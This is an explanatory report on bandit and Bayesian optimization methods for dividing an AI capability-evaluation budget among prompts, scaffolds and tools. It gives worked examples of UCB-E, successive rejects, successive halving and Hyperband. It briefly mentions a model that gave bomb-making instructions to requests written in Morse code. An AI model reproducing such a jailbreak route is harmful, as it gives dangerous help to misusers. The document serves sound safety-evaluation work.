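# Bandit and Bayesian optimization methods for allocating an AI evaluation budget

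## The search problem an evaluator faces

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, looking hardest for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A language model by itself only produces text from text, so the evaluator has to decide what instructions to give it, which tools to connect and how long to let it work. Each decision can change the score, and no evaluation budget is large enough to try every combination.

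Statisticians and computer scientists have long studied choices of this kind. *Multi-armed bandit* methods divide a limited number of trials among options whose payoffs are unknown. The name comes from the standard example of a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Bayesian optimization* methods fit a statistical model to the results so far and use its predictions to pick the next option to try. Both are adaptive, meaning that they use early results to choose later trials.

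### Why one model has many scores

A *configuration* is one complete way of running a model on a task. It consists of the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, any fine-tuning (extra training), the token budget (how much text the model may process, counted in word fragments) and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The *scaffold*, sometimes called a harness, is the program around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and retry.

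*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what a scaffold does at each step. It assembles a prompt from the task description, the list of tools and the history of the work. The model produces text. The scaffold reads that text as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string, carries out any tool call, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long, and stops the work after some number of steps. Between steps, the model retains only what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. If the scaffold drops an error message that the model needs, even a capable model will fail.

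The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Six leading models, all run in SEAL, differed by only 4.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the set-ups may explain part of the gap. They also cite a larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another on a 50-task coding benchmark.

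In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI reports smaller swings on a related benchmark, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. All of these models are at least a year old, so the swing may be smaller for the strongest models of late 2026. Configuration matters mainly on long tasks with tools, and some choices have little effect on other tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for an open model on 198 multiple-choice science questions, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than it varied across repeated runs with the same settings.

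The best scaffold for one model may not be the best for another, so a new model may need a new search. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and found that changing the scaffold can change which model scores higher. They measured how well two scaffolds agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, though the lowest was very uncertain. Scaffolds also changed which tasks a model solved without raising its total.

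### The score that matters for safety

*Elicitation* means finding configurations that bring out what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds in which several copies of the model criticise one another. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model did in an evaluation and what it could have done with better elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it is really a claim about one testing configuration.

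Average performance across configurations is useful to report for most products, but it is the wrong target for dangerous capabilities because someone misusing a model does not pick a configuration at random. Suppose three configurations pass 10%, 15% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks. An attacker who finds the 40% configuration will use it and may share it, so the average of about 22% understates what that attacker can do.

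The evaluator wants the best score among the configurations that a particular kind of misuser could plausibly build, which may be lower than the highest score possible. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A government may be able to build a configuration that needs months of expert fine-tuning, but a lone criminal probably could not. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models commit to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers relevant to each risk.

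METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed a practical standard for how much searching is enough. Under its example protocol, elicitation is inadequate if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. This standard is demanding because it covers configurations that the evaluator never tried. A confirmed high score shows that a capability exists, but a low score shows only that the tested configurations did not reveal it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 conference participants, concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

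### Why exhaustive testing fails

An evaluator with 8 prompts, 4 scaffolds, 5 tool sets and 4 token budgets can combine them into 8 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 640 configurations. A *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one task, and it yields a score, usually pass or fail. With 400 tasks, running every configuration once on every task would take 256,000 runs. Adding a choice of three fine-tuning recipes would triple that.

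Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full nine-benchmark leaderboard at more than $47,000. If that sum covers all 29,923 runs, a run costs about $1.60, and the evaluator's 256,000 runs would cost about $400,000 for one model and one kind of danger. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The European Commission's chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Eight prompts are also only a tiny selection from an unlimited number of possible wordings.

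There are two obvious ways to test fewer configurations. One is to start from a default configuration and vary one ingredient at a time, which takes only 18 configurations instead of 640. This works if the best prompt in one scaffold is also the best in the others, but fails if a prompt helps only in combination with a particular tool. The other is to test a single configuration very thoroughly. Hardy and colleagues calculated that, for ranking models apart from their scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds. Their calculation concerns average performance across scaffolds, whereas the safety evaluator wants the best. In both cases, more tasks make the scores of the tested configurations more exact but give no information about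 the untested ones.

### The problem in symbols

Let X be the set of candidate configurations and x any one of them. For pass/fail tasks, its mean score f(x) is the probability that x passes a task drawn at random from the kind under study. The evaluator does not know f(x). Each run of x costs c(x) and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, so a single run is a very noisy measurement of f(x). The evaluator chooses a configuration to run, sees the result, and chooses again until the total cost reaches the *budget* B, then recommends one configuration, x̂.

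The natural measure of success is *simple regret*, the true mean of the best configuration minus the true mean of the one recommended:

simple regret = max f(x) − f(x̂), where the maximum runs over all x in X.

Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, state the problem in almost exactly this form. In bandit terms, each configuration is an *arm* and each run is a *pull*, though Xie and colleagues count a batch of runs as one pull. A gambler loses winnings on every bad pull and so keeps returning to a machine that has paid well. An evaluator differs because a failed run costs no more than a successful one and only the final recommendation counts. Rules designed to maximise total winnings can therefore spend too many runs on the configuration that currently looks best and too few on the others.

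Simple regret is only part of the elicitation gap. Suppose the best configuration in X has a true pass rate of 42% and the search recommends one at 39%, so the simple regret is 3 points. If a misuser could build a scaffold outside X that reaches 55%, the elicitation gap is 16 points, and no method of searching X will recover the other 13 unless someone thinks of the better scaffold and adds it to X.

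### Three goals that call for different methods

Bandit researchers call finding the configuration with the highest mean *best-arm identification*, and they measure success at it by simple regret. This goal suits an evaluator who wants to know how reliably a model can do something when it is set up well.

A misuser who can retry many times may care little about reliability. Suppose configuration A has a 20% chance of passing each task on every attempt, while configuration B always passes the same 25% of tasks and always fails the rest. B has the higher mean pass rate. But with ten independent attempts per task, B still passes 25% of tasks, while A's chance of passing a given task at least once rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the attacker can recognise a success, or if failures have no consequences, A is much more dangerous. The goal here is to find the highest result reachable in many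 attempts, and a search that ranks configurations by their means can discard the configuration that achieves it.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to find many distinct hazards. Song and colleagues mention a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after release. A search for the single best configuration does not reward finding unusual flaws like this once it has found any reliable route to a harmful answer. Someone repairing safeguards needs the other routes too, including the weaker ones, so the search method must reward results for being different as well as for scoring high.

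### How far a budget goes

In a simplified example where every run costs the same, an evaluator has cut the list to 64 configurations and has 400 pass/fail tasks. An exhaustive test, with one run of each configuration on each task, would take 25,600 runs. The budget allows 3,840, or 15% of that.

The plainest plan gives each configuration an equal share, 60 runs on 60 different tasks. The *standard error* of a pass rate is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. One pass/fail result with pass probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so

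standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a true rate of 30% and 60 runs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/60) ≈ 0.059, or about 6 percentage points. Chance alone will often put the observed rate anywhere between 18% and 42%, which is two standard errors either way. Running all 400 tasks would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points.

Comparisons are harder still, since both scores are noisy. If two configurations with true pass rates of 30% and 35% each get 60 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, and the worse one will look better more than a quarter of the time. Making the 5-point difference equal to two standard errors would take about 700 runs per configuration, and the whole budget would cover only five configurations. Giving every configuration the same tasks helps somewhat, because a task equally hard for all of them does not affect their ranking.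 But equal allocation is still wasteful, because a configuration that has failed 19 of its first 20 tasks receives 40 more runs, as many as one that has passed nine of its first 20.

The formula also omits some sources of error. METR found that success can vary widely between repeated runs of an identical set-up, even with the temperature at zero. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 4 tasks out of 15, but that an exact repeat of another test moved from 11 passes to 13. Chance can easily explain a two-task shift in so small a sample. Anthropic found that up to 6% of tasks in its runs of a command-line benchmark were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Its system shut down any task that exceeded a memory or processor limit. In a search, such a limit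 could lower the scores of the configurations that use the most memory, and unlike chance variation, this error would not average out over extra runs.

Adaptive methods get more out of the 3,840 runs by making assumptions that elicitation may not satisfy. Nearly all of these methods assume that runs are independent and that each configuration's mean score stays stable during the search. Bayesian optimization usually also assumes that similar configurations score alike, so a result for one is evidence about its neighbours. Methods that begin with short or cheap tests need those tests to rank configurations roughly as the full evaluation would. Methods that weigh information against cost need a rough estimate of each run's cost before it starts.

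## Best-arm identification: finding the configuration with the highest mean

Best-arm identification methods shift runs from configurations that are clearly behind to those that might be best, whereas rules that maximise total reward favour whichever configuration is ahead. Suppose two configurations both pass about half their tasks and the evaluator has 200 runs. A reward-maximising rule might split the runs 180 to 20, which leaves a standard error of about 12 percentage points on the difference between the two scores. An even split would reduce it to about 7. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), which describes an early system for rewriting prompts, drew this distinction and treated choosing which candidate prompts to keep as best-arm identification.

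### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

In the *fixed-budget* version, the evaluator has T runs and tries to maximize the probability of identifying the configuration with the highest mean after using them. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the evaluator chooses an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%, and keeps testing until the evidence meets that standard, however many runs it takes. Capability evaluations usually have a deadline and a spending limit, so most are fixed-budget problems.

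In the fixed-confidence setting, some algorithms are optimal on every problem, at least when the permitted error is very small. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) explains that no such algorithm exists for a fixed budget. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to pick a method that does well on some problems and less well on others.

Certainty is expensive when scores are close. One simple certificate gives each of K configurations n runs and declares a winner, with error probability at most δ, if its observed lead exceeds

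2 × √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n).

With 64 configurations and δ = 5%, certifying a 15-point lead takes about 700 runs per configuration, and certifying a 2-point lead takes about 39,000. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) applied this kind of certificate in a study of how AI agents recover from a failed step. With 128 runs per option, the best option was certified 97.9% of the time when it led by 40 points, but even 512 runs per option were almost never enough when it led by 6. Adaptive fixed-confidence methods need fewer runs in total because they drop weak options early, but they still have to distinguish the best option from its close rivals.

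### Measuring how hard the choice is

The *gap* of a configuration, written Δ, is the best configuration's true mean minus its own. Halving a gap makes it about four times as expensive to detect, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The usual *hardness measure* therefore adds up the inverse squared gaps of every configuration except the best:

H = Σ 1/Δᵢ².

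Return to the evaluator with 64 configurations, 400 tasks and 3,840 runs. Suppose first that there is a clear leader: one configuration passes 45% of tasks, three pass 30% and sixty pass 20%. The three runners-up have gaps of 0.15 and contribute 1/0.15² ≈ 44 each. The other sixty have gaps of 0.25 and contribute 16 each. So

H = 3 × 44.4 + 60 × 16 ≈ 1,093.

Now raise the three runners-up to 43% and leave everything else alone. Each contributes 1/0.02² = 2,500, and

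H = 3 × 2,500 + 60 × 16 = 8,460.

The three near-ties make H almost eight times as large. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), identifying the best option takes on the order of H runs, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The evaluator's 3,840 runs are about three and a half times H without the near-ties and less than half of H with them.

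H measures how hard it is to identify the single best configuration, which is a stricter goal than a safety evaluator needs. Picking a 43% configuration instead of the 45% one counts as an error, but the simple regret is only 2 percentage points. Near-ties raise H the most, yet choosing wrongly between them adds the least regret.

### UCB-E

Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck proposed two fixed-budget methods in 2010, UCB-E and successive rejects. The first belongs to the *upper confidence bound* family, which ranks each option by how good it could plausibly be. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, adapted it to language models under the name BanditEval. Their version works as follows:

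1. Give every configuration an infinite bound, so that each gets at least one run.
2. Pick the configuration with the highest bound and run it on a task chosen at random from those it has not tried.
3. Recompute its bound as (observed pass rate) + √(a/n), where n is its number of runs so far and a is a constant that sets how much to explore.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is gone, then recommend the configuration with the highest observed pass rate.

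With a = 1, the added margin is at least two standard errors for pass/fail results. A configuration with 9 passes in 20 runs has a bound of 0.45 + 0.22 = 0.67. A configuration with 2 passes in 5 runs has a bound of 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so it gets the next run even though its pass rate is lower. A configuration with 1 pass in 20 runs has a bound of 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27, and it will never be tested again as long as the leader's observed pass rate stays near 45%.

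The same arithmetic explains H. After 16 runs, a configuration that passes 20% of tasks has a bound of 0.20 + 1/√16 = 0.45, so it can no longer beat a leader at 45%. This configuration also contributes exactly 16 to H, so in this example H is roughly the number of runs needed to rule out all the rivals.

For K configurations and T runs, the theory guarantees that

probability of a wrong choice ≤ 2TK × exp(−(T − K)/(18H)).

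The error falls exponentially as the budget grows, and multiplying H by eight requires about eight times as many runs for the same exponential factor. The formula is too loose to use for setting an actual budget. In the clear-leader example, it gives a bound of about 400,000 on a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Lowering that bound to 5% would take about 409,000 runs, sixteen times as many as testing everything.

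The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because it requires setting a from H, which depends on the unknown gaps. The formula gives a = 2.4 for the case with a clear leader and 0.3 for the case with near-ties. Zhou and colleagues instead used a = 1 throughout, which worked best on all their datasets.

### Successive rejects

Successive rejects needs no such constant. It divides the budget into K − 1 phases. In each phase it brings every surviving configuration up to the same number of runs, then discards the one with the lowest pass rate over all its runs so far. The last survivor is the recommendation. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) gives the schedule: when j configurations remain, each should have had

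T / (j × L) runs, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

For 64 configurations, L is about 4.24, so with 3,840 runs the formula becomes roughly 905/j. The first rejection comes after each configuration has had 14 runs. When 32 configurations remain, each has had 28. The last eight have 113 runs each and the last four have 226, compared with 60 under equal allocation. The final two should get about 450 runs each, but there are only 400 tasks, so the evaluator must repeat some tasks or stop at 400 runs each.

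Successive rejects discards only the worst-scoring configuration after the first 14 runs of each, so the best configuration is lost at that cut only if it finishes last of 64. In the clear-leader example, a rough calculation gives a chance of a wrong final choice of about one in ten for equal allocation and about one in a hundred for successive rejects. The method helps much less with near-ties. If the last two configurations have true rates of 45% and 43% and each gets 400 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, and the weaker one will finish ahead more than a quarter of the time.

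Khair and Komiyama compared methods by how fast the error falls as the budget grows, adjusted for H, on the worst-case problem. They found that with many options, the original schedule achieves about a quarter of the best possible rate. Their revised schedule achieves at least eleven twelfths by making early cuts sooner and saving more of the budget for the end. In the running example, it would make the first cut after 8 runs and give each finalist about 900 runs, more than twice the number of tasks available, so the original schedule suits this evaluator better. In the simulations, the revised schedule often made fewer errors, but its harsher early cuts hurt its accuracy in one kind of problem.

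### What both methods assume

Each run should be an independent draw. Runs are not independent if a scaffold saves notes from one task and reads them on the next, since an early lucky discovery can raise all later scores. Tasks must also come in random order. If the easy ones come first, a configuration with few runs looks better than it is.

Each configuration's mean must stay fixed during the search. It could change if a company updates the model behind its API, or if engineers fix a bug in a shared tool halfway through. Successive rejects is especially vulnerable to such changes because it cannot bring back a configuration it has already discarded.

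Both methods also start with a finite list of configurations. In practice, elicitation teams add to that list during the search, as they read transcripts, see why the model failed and write a better prompt. UCB-E can include a new configuration by giving it an infinite initial bound, although its guarantee no longer applies. Successive rejects sets its schedule from the initial number of configurations, so the team would have to start a new search with the remaining configurations and the new one.

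### Filling in the missing scores

In their basic forms, UCB-E and successive rejects estimate each configuration's mean only from its own runs. But configurations of the same model tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so a run of one can be evidence about another.

Zhou and colleagues used this similarity in a second method, UCB-E-LRF (LRF stands for *low-rank factorization*). It treats the scores as a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each task. In the simplest case, rank one, every score is the product of a number for the row (how strong the configuration is) and a number for the column (how easy the task is). If a strong configuration scores 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones, and a weak one scores 0.4 on easy tasks, the model predicts 0.2 for the weak one on hard tasks. If the pattern held exactly and scores had no noise, 64 + 400 − 1 = 463 cells would be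 enough to work out all 25,600.

Real scores are noisy, so the method also estimates how far to trust each prediction. It fills a randomly chosen 5% of the table, then fits 64 factorizations, each with some of the results left out. The spread of the 64 predictions for a cell measures its uncertainty. The method picks the configuration with the highest predicted mean plus an allowance for uncertainty, runs it on the tasks whose predictions are least certain, and refits.

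The team tested both methods on complete tables of scores, revealing each score only when a method selected it. The tables came from AlpacaEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (physical common sense).

| Options compared | Benchmark | Options × tasks | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | AlpacaEval | 154 × 805 | 966 |
| The same, without GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval | 153 × 805 | 4,462 |
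| Models and sampling settings | PIQA | 103 × 1,000 | 10,273 |
| Models and sampling settings | GSM8K | 122 × 1,000 | 20,562 |
| Prompts for one model, Tulu-7B | PIQA | 177 × 1,546 | 66,284 |
| Prompts for one model, Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 205 × 784 | 107,445 |

Across these datasets, UCB-E and UCB-E-LRF typically found a best option with 5–15% of the runs of a full evaluation. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, they needed 8%, while random-sampling methods needed 80–90%. UCB-E was slightly better on the easy datasets. On the two prompt datasets, UCB-E-LRF reached high precision with fewer runs than UCB-E, a difference of about 10% of the full evaluation.

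Those two prompt datasets are the most relevant to a capability evaluator, because they compare ways of running a single model. They have the highest H values of the six datasets because most prompts scored about the same. Scores can vary more across scaffolds and tools than across prompts, which would make the best configuration easier to find.

### Sharing through features, or through the same tasks

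Another way to share information between configurations is to describe each one by known features, or *covariates*. PromptEval, published by Felipe Polo and colleagues in 2024, did this for prompts. Xie and colleagues adapted it for comparison with their own cost-aware method, using the model's identity and a numerical representation of the prompt template's wording as features. A result for one template then shifts the predictions for similar templates. They left PromptEval out of their test on AlpacaEval because its model is built for pass/fail answers and AlpacaEval scores are continuous.

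*Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much features can help in theory. If a configuration's mean is a weighted sum of d features, d times the largest single term replaces the sum of inverse squared gaps in the error bound. Suppose the 64 configurations are all the combinations of four prompts, four scaffolds and four tool sets, and that each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A baseline and three adjustments for each kind of ingredient then determine all 64 means, so d is 10. With the clear leader, the hardness term falls from 1,093 to 10 × 44 = 440. With the near-ties, it rises from 8,460 to 25,000, so the features give no advantage. The constants in the two bounds differ, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. In experiments on two summarization datasets, where prompts also had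 to satisfy a second criterion, the feature-based methods recovered more than 80% and 90% of the best permissible prompt's score, compared with 20–50% for the baselines.

The simplest way to exploit similarity is to give every configuration the same tasks. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) builds this into successive rejects. Its method, Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), compares the surviving models on identical questions.

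Running configurations on the same tasks saves runs by reducing the variance of the difference between their scores. For the earlier configurations at 45% and 43%, the difference on one task has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49 if their runs are independent. If they instead run on the same tasks and disagree on only 10% of them, with the better one alone passing 6% and the other alone passing 4%, the variance drops to about 0.10. To make the 2-point gap equal to two standard errors, the evaluator then needs about 1,000 shared tasks instead of 4,900 separate ones for each configuration.

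SySRs has no constants to tune, and its guarantee is stronger when the models are more alike. Lyu and colleagues report a lower average error rate than any competing method across 15 standard benchmarks, and say it can cut the budget needed to find the best model by a factor of three. SySRs is safer than filling in missing scores because it never replaces a run with a prediction. If the configurations are unlike one another, the evaluator loses most of the saving, but the comparison remains fair.

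### When a new tool solves new tasks

Predicted scores can be badly wrong when a new configuration solves tasks that every earlier one failed, which is the case that matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that every configuration so far has failed the same 100 of the 400 tasks, and the evaluator then adds a configuration with a new tool that can solve 60 of them. A rank-one factorization gives each of the 100 tasks an easiness of zero, and it multiplies easiness by strength to predict a score. It therefore predicts that the new configuration will fail all 100, and underestimates its mean by 15 percentage points.

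UCB-E-LRF's way of choosing tasks makes this worse. All 64 factorizations are fitted to the same column of zeros and give the same prediction, so the estimated uncertainty for the cell is low and the method does not prioritize testing it. The search can miss the new ability unless the initial random 5% includes some of those tasks.

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces a fix called PULSE. It also predicts the missing scores, but it picks each configuration's next tasks at random and uses the results to correct the total. In the example, scores on randomly chosen tasks would exceed the predictions by 0.6 on average, and multiplying that error by 100 tasks adds back the missing 60 passes. The estimate is correct on average however bad the predictions are, and the method gives the predictions less weight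 when they are uninformative. On tables covering thousands of models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time. A version that used the predictions without correction did worse than plain UCB-E at every budget.

Some evidence suggests that agent configurations break the simple pattern. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds built on the same model, GPT-4o, on 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, the five together solved 184, and only 52 issues were solved by all five. If stronger scaffolds solved everything that weaker ones did, the combined total would also have been 147. Chance variation between runs probably accounts for part of the difference between 147 and 184. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three sets of agent tasks, and for four of the models the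 best scaffold changed from one set to another. A rank-one table cannot represent that, because it ranks configurations in the same order on every task.

### Tests on agents

The savings reported for BanditEval, SySRs and PULSE come from question-answering and similar benchmarks, where a run is a single response. Agent tasks are longer and costlier, and there are usually fewer of them. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) replayed past agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, including runs of 34 agents on 48 software-repair tasks. They tested successive halving, which is similar to successive rejects but drops half the candidates at a time. Their target was to choose an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one 80% of the time. Successive halving reached this target for $354, compared with $5,400 for running everything.

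That target is lenient, because 48 tasks are too few to separate about 40% of the pairs of agents. Two agents must differ by at least 12.5 points before a standard paired test can tell them apart, even if every disagreement favours the same one. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the top-scoring affordable agent only 60.5% of the time. But its choices scored just 1.4 points below that agent on average, and the size of the shortfall matters more to a capability evaluator than how often the method picks the top agent. The replay let the method see each run's cost in advance, and its advantage over the alternatives shrank without that information. The candidates included different models as well as different scaffolds, so the gaps between their scores may be wider than those between configurations of one model.

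Bandit methods also struggle with very hard tasks, because they can't distinguish configurations that all score zero. This problem is likely to arise in tests of dangerous capabilities. Xu and colleagues ran three recovery strategies from 12 points at which an agent had already failed a command-line task. With one attempt per strategy, repeated tests of the weakest model agreed on the "best" strategies 85% of the time, but only because every strategy had failed, leaving them tied at zero. The chosen strategies succeeded 1.4% of the time. Given such ties, successive rejects would discard configurations according to its tie-breaking rule. None of these studies used dangerous-capability tasks. An evaluator whose configurations nearly all score zero needs easier tasks or partial credit before an adaptive method can help.

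## Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive rejects drops one configuration at a time, so with 64 configurations it stops to compare scores 63 times. *Successive halving* drops half of the remaining configurations at a time, so it stops only six times. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced it as a fixed-budget method with no constants to tune.

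### Six rounds of 640 runs

With K configurations and T runs, successive halving works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂K rounds, rounding the number of rounds up.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the surviving configurations.
3. Drop the half with the lower pass rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one configuration is left, and recommend it.

The running example has 64 configurations and 3,840 runs, which gives six rounds of 640 runs.

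| Round | Configurations | Runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 | 4 | 160 |
| 6 | 2 | 320 |

Ten runs give only a rough score. If one configuration's true pass rate is 40% and another's is 30%, the better one scores lower about 24% of the time after 10 independent runs each, and ties another 17% of the time. Equal allocation gives each configuration 60 runs, which reduces the chance that the better one scores lower to about 11%. Halving can tolerate rougher scores in the first round because a configuration only has to finish in the top half. If both configurations reach the last round, they get 320 runs each, and the better one scores lower about 0.3% of the time.

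The first cut is the riskiest. In the earlier clear-leader case, a rough calculation gives a 6% chance that this cut removes the leader. By comparison, the chance of a wrong final choice is about 1% with successive rejects and 10% with equal allocation.

Reusing results from earlier rounds reduces the risk of eliminating the leader early. In the schedule above, each of the two finalists would get 630 runs, although there are only 400 tasks. The evaluator can instead make each round's task set include the previous one, so that survivors run only the tasks they have not yet tried. Sets of 19, 38, 76, 152, 304 and 400 tasks use exactly 3,840 runs in total. Starting with 19 tasks lowers the chance of eliminating the leader in the first round to between 1% and 2%.

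Halving also copes well with near-ties if the evaluator only needs a good configuration. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analyzed the chance that its choice falls more than some amount ε below the best. Number the configurations from best to worst, let Δᵢ be the gap of the i-th, and let g(ε) be the number within ε of the best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance falls exponentially with T/H₂(ε), provided T is large enough, where

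H₂(ε) = (1/g(ε/2)) × max i/Δᵢ², with the maximum over all i > g(ε).

The earlier near-tie case had one configuration at 45%, three at 43% and sixty at 20%. If the evaluator needs the best configuration, ε is zero and H₂ is 4/0.02² = 10,000. If a 4-point shortfall is acceptable, H₂ drops to (64/0.25²)/4 = 256. The algorithm does not need ε as an input.

### Tests on agent scaffolds

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used halving to choose among agent scaffolds. In each search, one language model proposed 80 scaffolds for a smaller model. The team ran the first ten scaffolds on all 300 search tasks and each later one on only 60. It then picked a winner by halving, using overlapping sets of 30, 60, 120 and 300 tasks.

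Across four benchmarks of question answering, fact checking and instruction following, the chosen scaffolds averaged 70.8% on new tasks under one search program and 72.3% under another. Running every scaffold on every search task gave 69.7% and 70.9%, respectively, and took about twice as many runs. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated searches, so the safest conclusion is that halving the runs did no harm. Skipping the final halving stage lowered the average by 1.7 points in the one search program where the team tried it.

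The team also replayed searches in which it knew every scaffold's full score, and checked how often results on 60 tasks correctly ordered pairs of scaffolds whose full scores were within 3 points of each other. The order was correct for 62.6% of pairs when each scaffold had its own random tasks, 64.9% when all scaffolds shared the same random tasks, and 73.2% when they shared tasks on which earlier scaffolds had produced mixed results.

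The earlier replay by Srinivasan and Menzies covered seven agent benchmarks. When every method was given each run's cost in advance, halving reached the target most cheaply on six and tied on the seventh. Without that information, it was cheapest on four. Their version gave each agent an equal amount of money per round and ranked untested agents last, so with a small budget it could drop an expensive agent without running it. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every agent the same number of tasks in the first round.

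### Many short tests or a few long ones

The evaluator has to choose how many configurations successive halving starts with. The full list in the first example had 640 combinations. Halving all of them would take ten rounds of 384 runs each. The first round would then have less than one run per configuration, so the evaluator has to start with a sample.

Suppose one configuration in 50 is strong. A random sample of 8 has about a 15% chance of including a strong one, a sample of 64 about 73%, and a sample of 256 more than 99%. But with 256 configurations, the budget allows only one run of each before the first cut, and a configuration that passes 45% of tasks fails that run more often than not. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, call this tradeoff the "n versus B/n" problem, where n is the number of configurations and B the budget. The best n depends on how rare strong configurations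 are and how quickly testing reveals them, and the evaluator usually knows neither in advance.

### Hyperband's brackets

Hyperband hedges by running successive halving several times with different values of n. Each of these searches is a *bracket*. The user chooses R, the length of the longest test measured in units of the shortest one, and η, the factor by which each round shrinks the field and lengthens the test. The largest bracket number, s_max, is log R to the base η, rounded down. For each s from s_max down to 0, the bracket starts with

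n = (s_max + 1) × ηˢ/(s + 1) configurations, rounded up, and tests of length R/ηˢ.

For the running example, let the shortest test be 9 tasks, R be 27 units (243 tasks) and η be 3, which gives four brackets. Each cell below gives the number of configurations and the number of tasks each configuration runs.

| Bracket | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
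| s = 3 | 27 × 9 | 9 × 27 | 3 × 81 | 1 × 243 | 972 |
| s = 2 | 12 × 27 | 4 × 81 | 1 × 243 | | 891 |
| s = 1 | 6 × 81 | 2 × 243 | | | 972 |
| s = 0 | 4 × 243 | | | | 972 |

The total is 3,807 runs. Bracket 3 suits a problem where short tests are informative and strong configurations are rare. Bracket 0 is plain random search, which gives four configurations the full test without relying on short ones. The original algorithm returns the best result from any stage, but a top score on nine pass/fail tasks could easily be luck, so the evaluator should choose the winner from the eight configurations that complete 243 tasks.

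Because this plan hedges, it tries 49 configurations instead of 64 and spends only a quarter of the budget on each approach. Li and colleagues say Hyperband can take up to s_max + 1 times as much work as a single bracket, which is four times here. When they tuned a small image classifier, an intermediate bracket did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On three larger image-recognition problems, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, but repeating the most aggressive bracket alone did much better than Hyperband on two of them. An evaluator with good evidence that short tests are reliable should therefore skip the cautious brackets.

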